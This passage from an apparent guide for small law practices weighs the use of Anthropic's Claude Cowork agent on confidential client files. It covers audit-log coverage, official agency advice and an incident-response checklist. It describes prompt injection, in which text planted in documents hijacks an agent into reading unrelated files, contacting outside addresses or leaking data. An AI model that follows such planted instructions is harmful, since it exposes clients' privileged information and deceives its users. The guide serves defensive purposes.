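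The advertising is much bolder. On its product page, Anthropic invites customers to point Claude at a folder of incoming contracts or budget files and come back to finished work. Incoming contracts are untrusted content, and budget files are financial documents. According to its release notes, Anthropic also released a test version of Personal Finance in late 2026, which lets people in the US link their bank and investment accounts to Claude. This doesn't strictly contradict the warning about financial documents, which concerns local files, but a customer could easily conclude that financial data is now fine to share.

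Lawyers get a similar mixture. When Anthropic launched a set of legal tools in May, it reported that legal professionals had become the most engaged Cowork users of any group of office workers (Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026)). Its deployment guide, Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry*, suggests using Claude to review discovery documents and code them for privilege, which means giving it privileged documents to read. The guide's advice on protecting privilege covers access controls, training and data retention, but not planted text. It says Cowork can access only what the user can already open through a connector, but in a two-person office that may be every file. The guide sensibly recommends starting with standard work and warns against trying Claude on novel or high-stakes matters without strong human review.

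Where the two conflict, a small practice should give more weight to the safety advice, because Anthropic has a commercial reason to play down its product's risks and little reason to exaggerate them.

### Whether Cowork appears in audit logs

Cowork sessions now appear in one of Anthropic's compliance records, but not in its audit log. The March 2026 version of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that Cowork activity was missing from audit logs, data exports and the Compliance API, which lets a company's software retrieve records of how its staff use Claude. Anthropic told organisations that needed an audit trail not to enable Cowork for regulated work.

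In August, Anthropic added Cowork to the Compliance API. A company can now retrieve a transcript of each session, including prompts, replies and tool calls, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. For the audit log, which is still separate, Anthropic's *Access audit logs* lists events such as sign-ins, file uploads and new chats, but none specific to Cowork. Harmonic Security found no Cowork events in the log in September.

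Both records require an Enterprise plan, so the two lawyers on a Team plan get neither. They can still send activity records to their own monitoring system, but Anthropic explains that these leave out the text of prompts and replies and the details of tool calls by default. These activity records would show which folders a user had attached, but not which address the agent had contacted.

A simpler option for a small office is to save a copy of each session's conversation in the client's file. The copy may omit details of the agent's actions that a proper log would record, but it costs nothing and shows which precautions the lawyers took.

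### Whether to use agents on client files at all

The strictest official advice comes from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. On 1 May 2026 they published joint guidance (CISA, 2026), *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It recommends never giving an agent broad access to sensitive data, and using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A practice that followed this literally could have an agent draft marketing material or tidy blank templates, but could not give it the supplier's 600 documents.

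LLRX is slightly more permissive. It says that today's agents, as commonly used, are often too risky for sensitive legal matters but may be useful for "carefully bounded, reversible tasks", and that lawyers have no urgent need to adopt the most powerful versions. It quotes the agencies' guidance but omits the stricter sentence about non-sensitive tasks. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* allows people at the college to use Cowork, but tells them to connect only the folders a task needs and to keep financial records and personal documents out of them.

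All three accept some use of agents. They differ on whether confidential files can ever be part of a bounded task.

The case for keeping client files away from agents is that nobody can undo a leak once a stranger has read, for example, a client's therapy notes. Other mistakes are easier to fix, since a backup can restore a deleted file and a lawyer can correct a bad summary before relying on it. A small practice also has no security team to notice when an agent follows planted instructions. It may lose little by waiting, because the products are improving quickly. The agencies add that an organisation should consider other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes.

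The agencies wrote mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, where a hijacked agent could do far more damage than in a law office, so their rule may be too strict for a small practice. On the other hand, those organisations can afford monitoring that a small practice can't.

One reason to use an agent within limits is the time it can save. If a lawyer needs three minutes to sort and summarise each document, 600 documents take 30 hours. Either the client pays for those hours or the office reads less carefully, and tired readers miss things too. Anthropic reports that Claude cut the time its legal team spends on a privacy assessment from about two hours to 30 minutes. But Anthropic sells Claude, and its team was working largely from the company's earlier assessments. Lawyers handling an opponent's documents would save less, because they also have to set up the folders and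 check the results.

Staff may also ignore a ban. Someone under pressure can open a personal account and attach the whole shared drive, with none of the office's precautions. According to Harmonic Security, Enterprise customers can block personal Claude accounts on their network, but Team customers can't. An approved set-up that staff will use may therefore be safer than a ban.

The better choice depends on what could leak and how much time the agent would save. Limited use is defensible for the supplier's documents, because the opponent already has them, the agent needs no outside connection, and the job would otherwise take days. The case for waiting is stronger for therapy notes or settlement advice, because a leak could harm the client for years and a person can often read those files in an hour or two.

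### When an agent behaves oddly

Warning signs include the agent opening files or websites nobody mentioned, straying beyond the task, changing the subject, or asking for sensitive information without a reason. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that organisations write and test a response plan. A two-lawyer practice needs only a single printed page that includes the telephone numbers of its insurer and an IT specialist.

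1. Stop the task in the agent's own app, or from another device signed in to the same account. Shutting the laptop isn't enough, because a Cowork session in the cloud keeps running, as Anthropic explains.

2. Disconnect the agent from everything it can use. Closing the Claude desktop app cuts a cloud session off from the computer's files and browser, but not from email or other online connectors, so the user has to disconnect those separately. Scheduled tasks also need pausing. If the agent runs on the computer itself, disconnect the computer from the internet.

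3. Preserve the logs and files. The instinct to delete the suspicious task is a mistake, because Anthropic removes a deleted task from the user's history immediately and from its own storage within 30 days. Save the conversation, take screenshots, note the time, and keep the document that seems to have caused the problem, clearly labelled so that nobody gives it to another agent. Save any files the agent has produced as well, since a cloud session doesn't keep working files that Claude hasn't delivered. An Enterprise customer should also retrieve the transcript through the Compliance API.

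4. Revoke access and keys. Using a different device, withdraw the agent's permission in the settings of each connected service, such as the email provider, and sign out of all open sessions. Change any passwords and replace any access keys that were in files the agent could open. Withdrawing access from the agent doesn't help if an attacker already has the password.

5. Find out what the agent could reach, then what it actually did. Begin with a list of the attached folders, connectors, signed-in websites and saved memories. Check the sent mail, sharing links and email forwarding rules, and compare the files with the untouched originals. Look for new scheduled tasks and altered instruction files. Don't rely on the agent's own explanation, because the planted text may still be influencing it.

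6. Take advice on notice the same day, from a lawyer who handles data breaches or from the professional body's ethics helpline. Some deadlines are as short as 72 hours. Tell the insurer at the same time, because a policy may require prompt notice and late notice could put the cover at risk.
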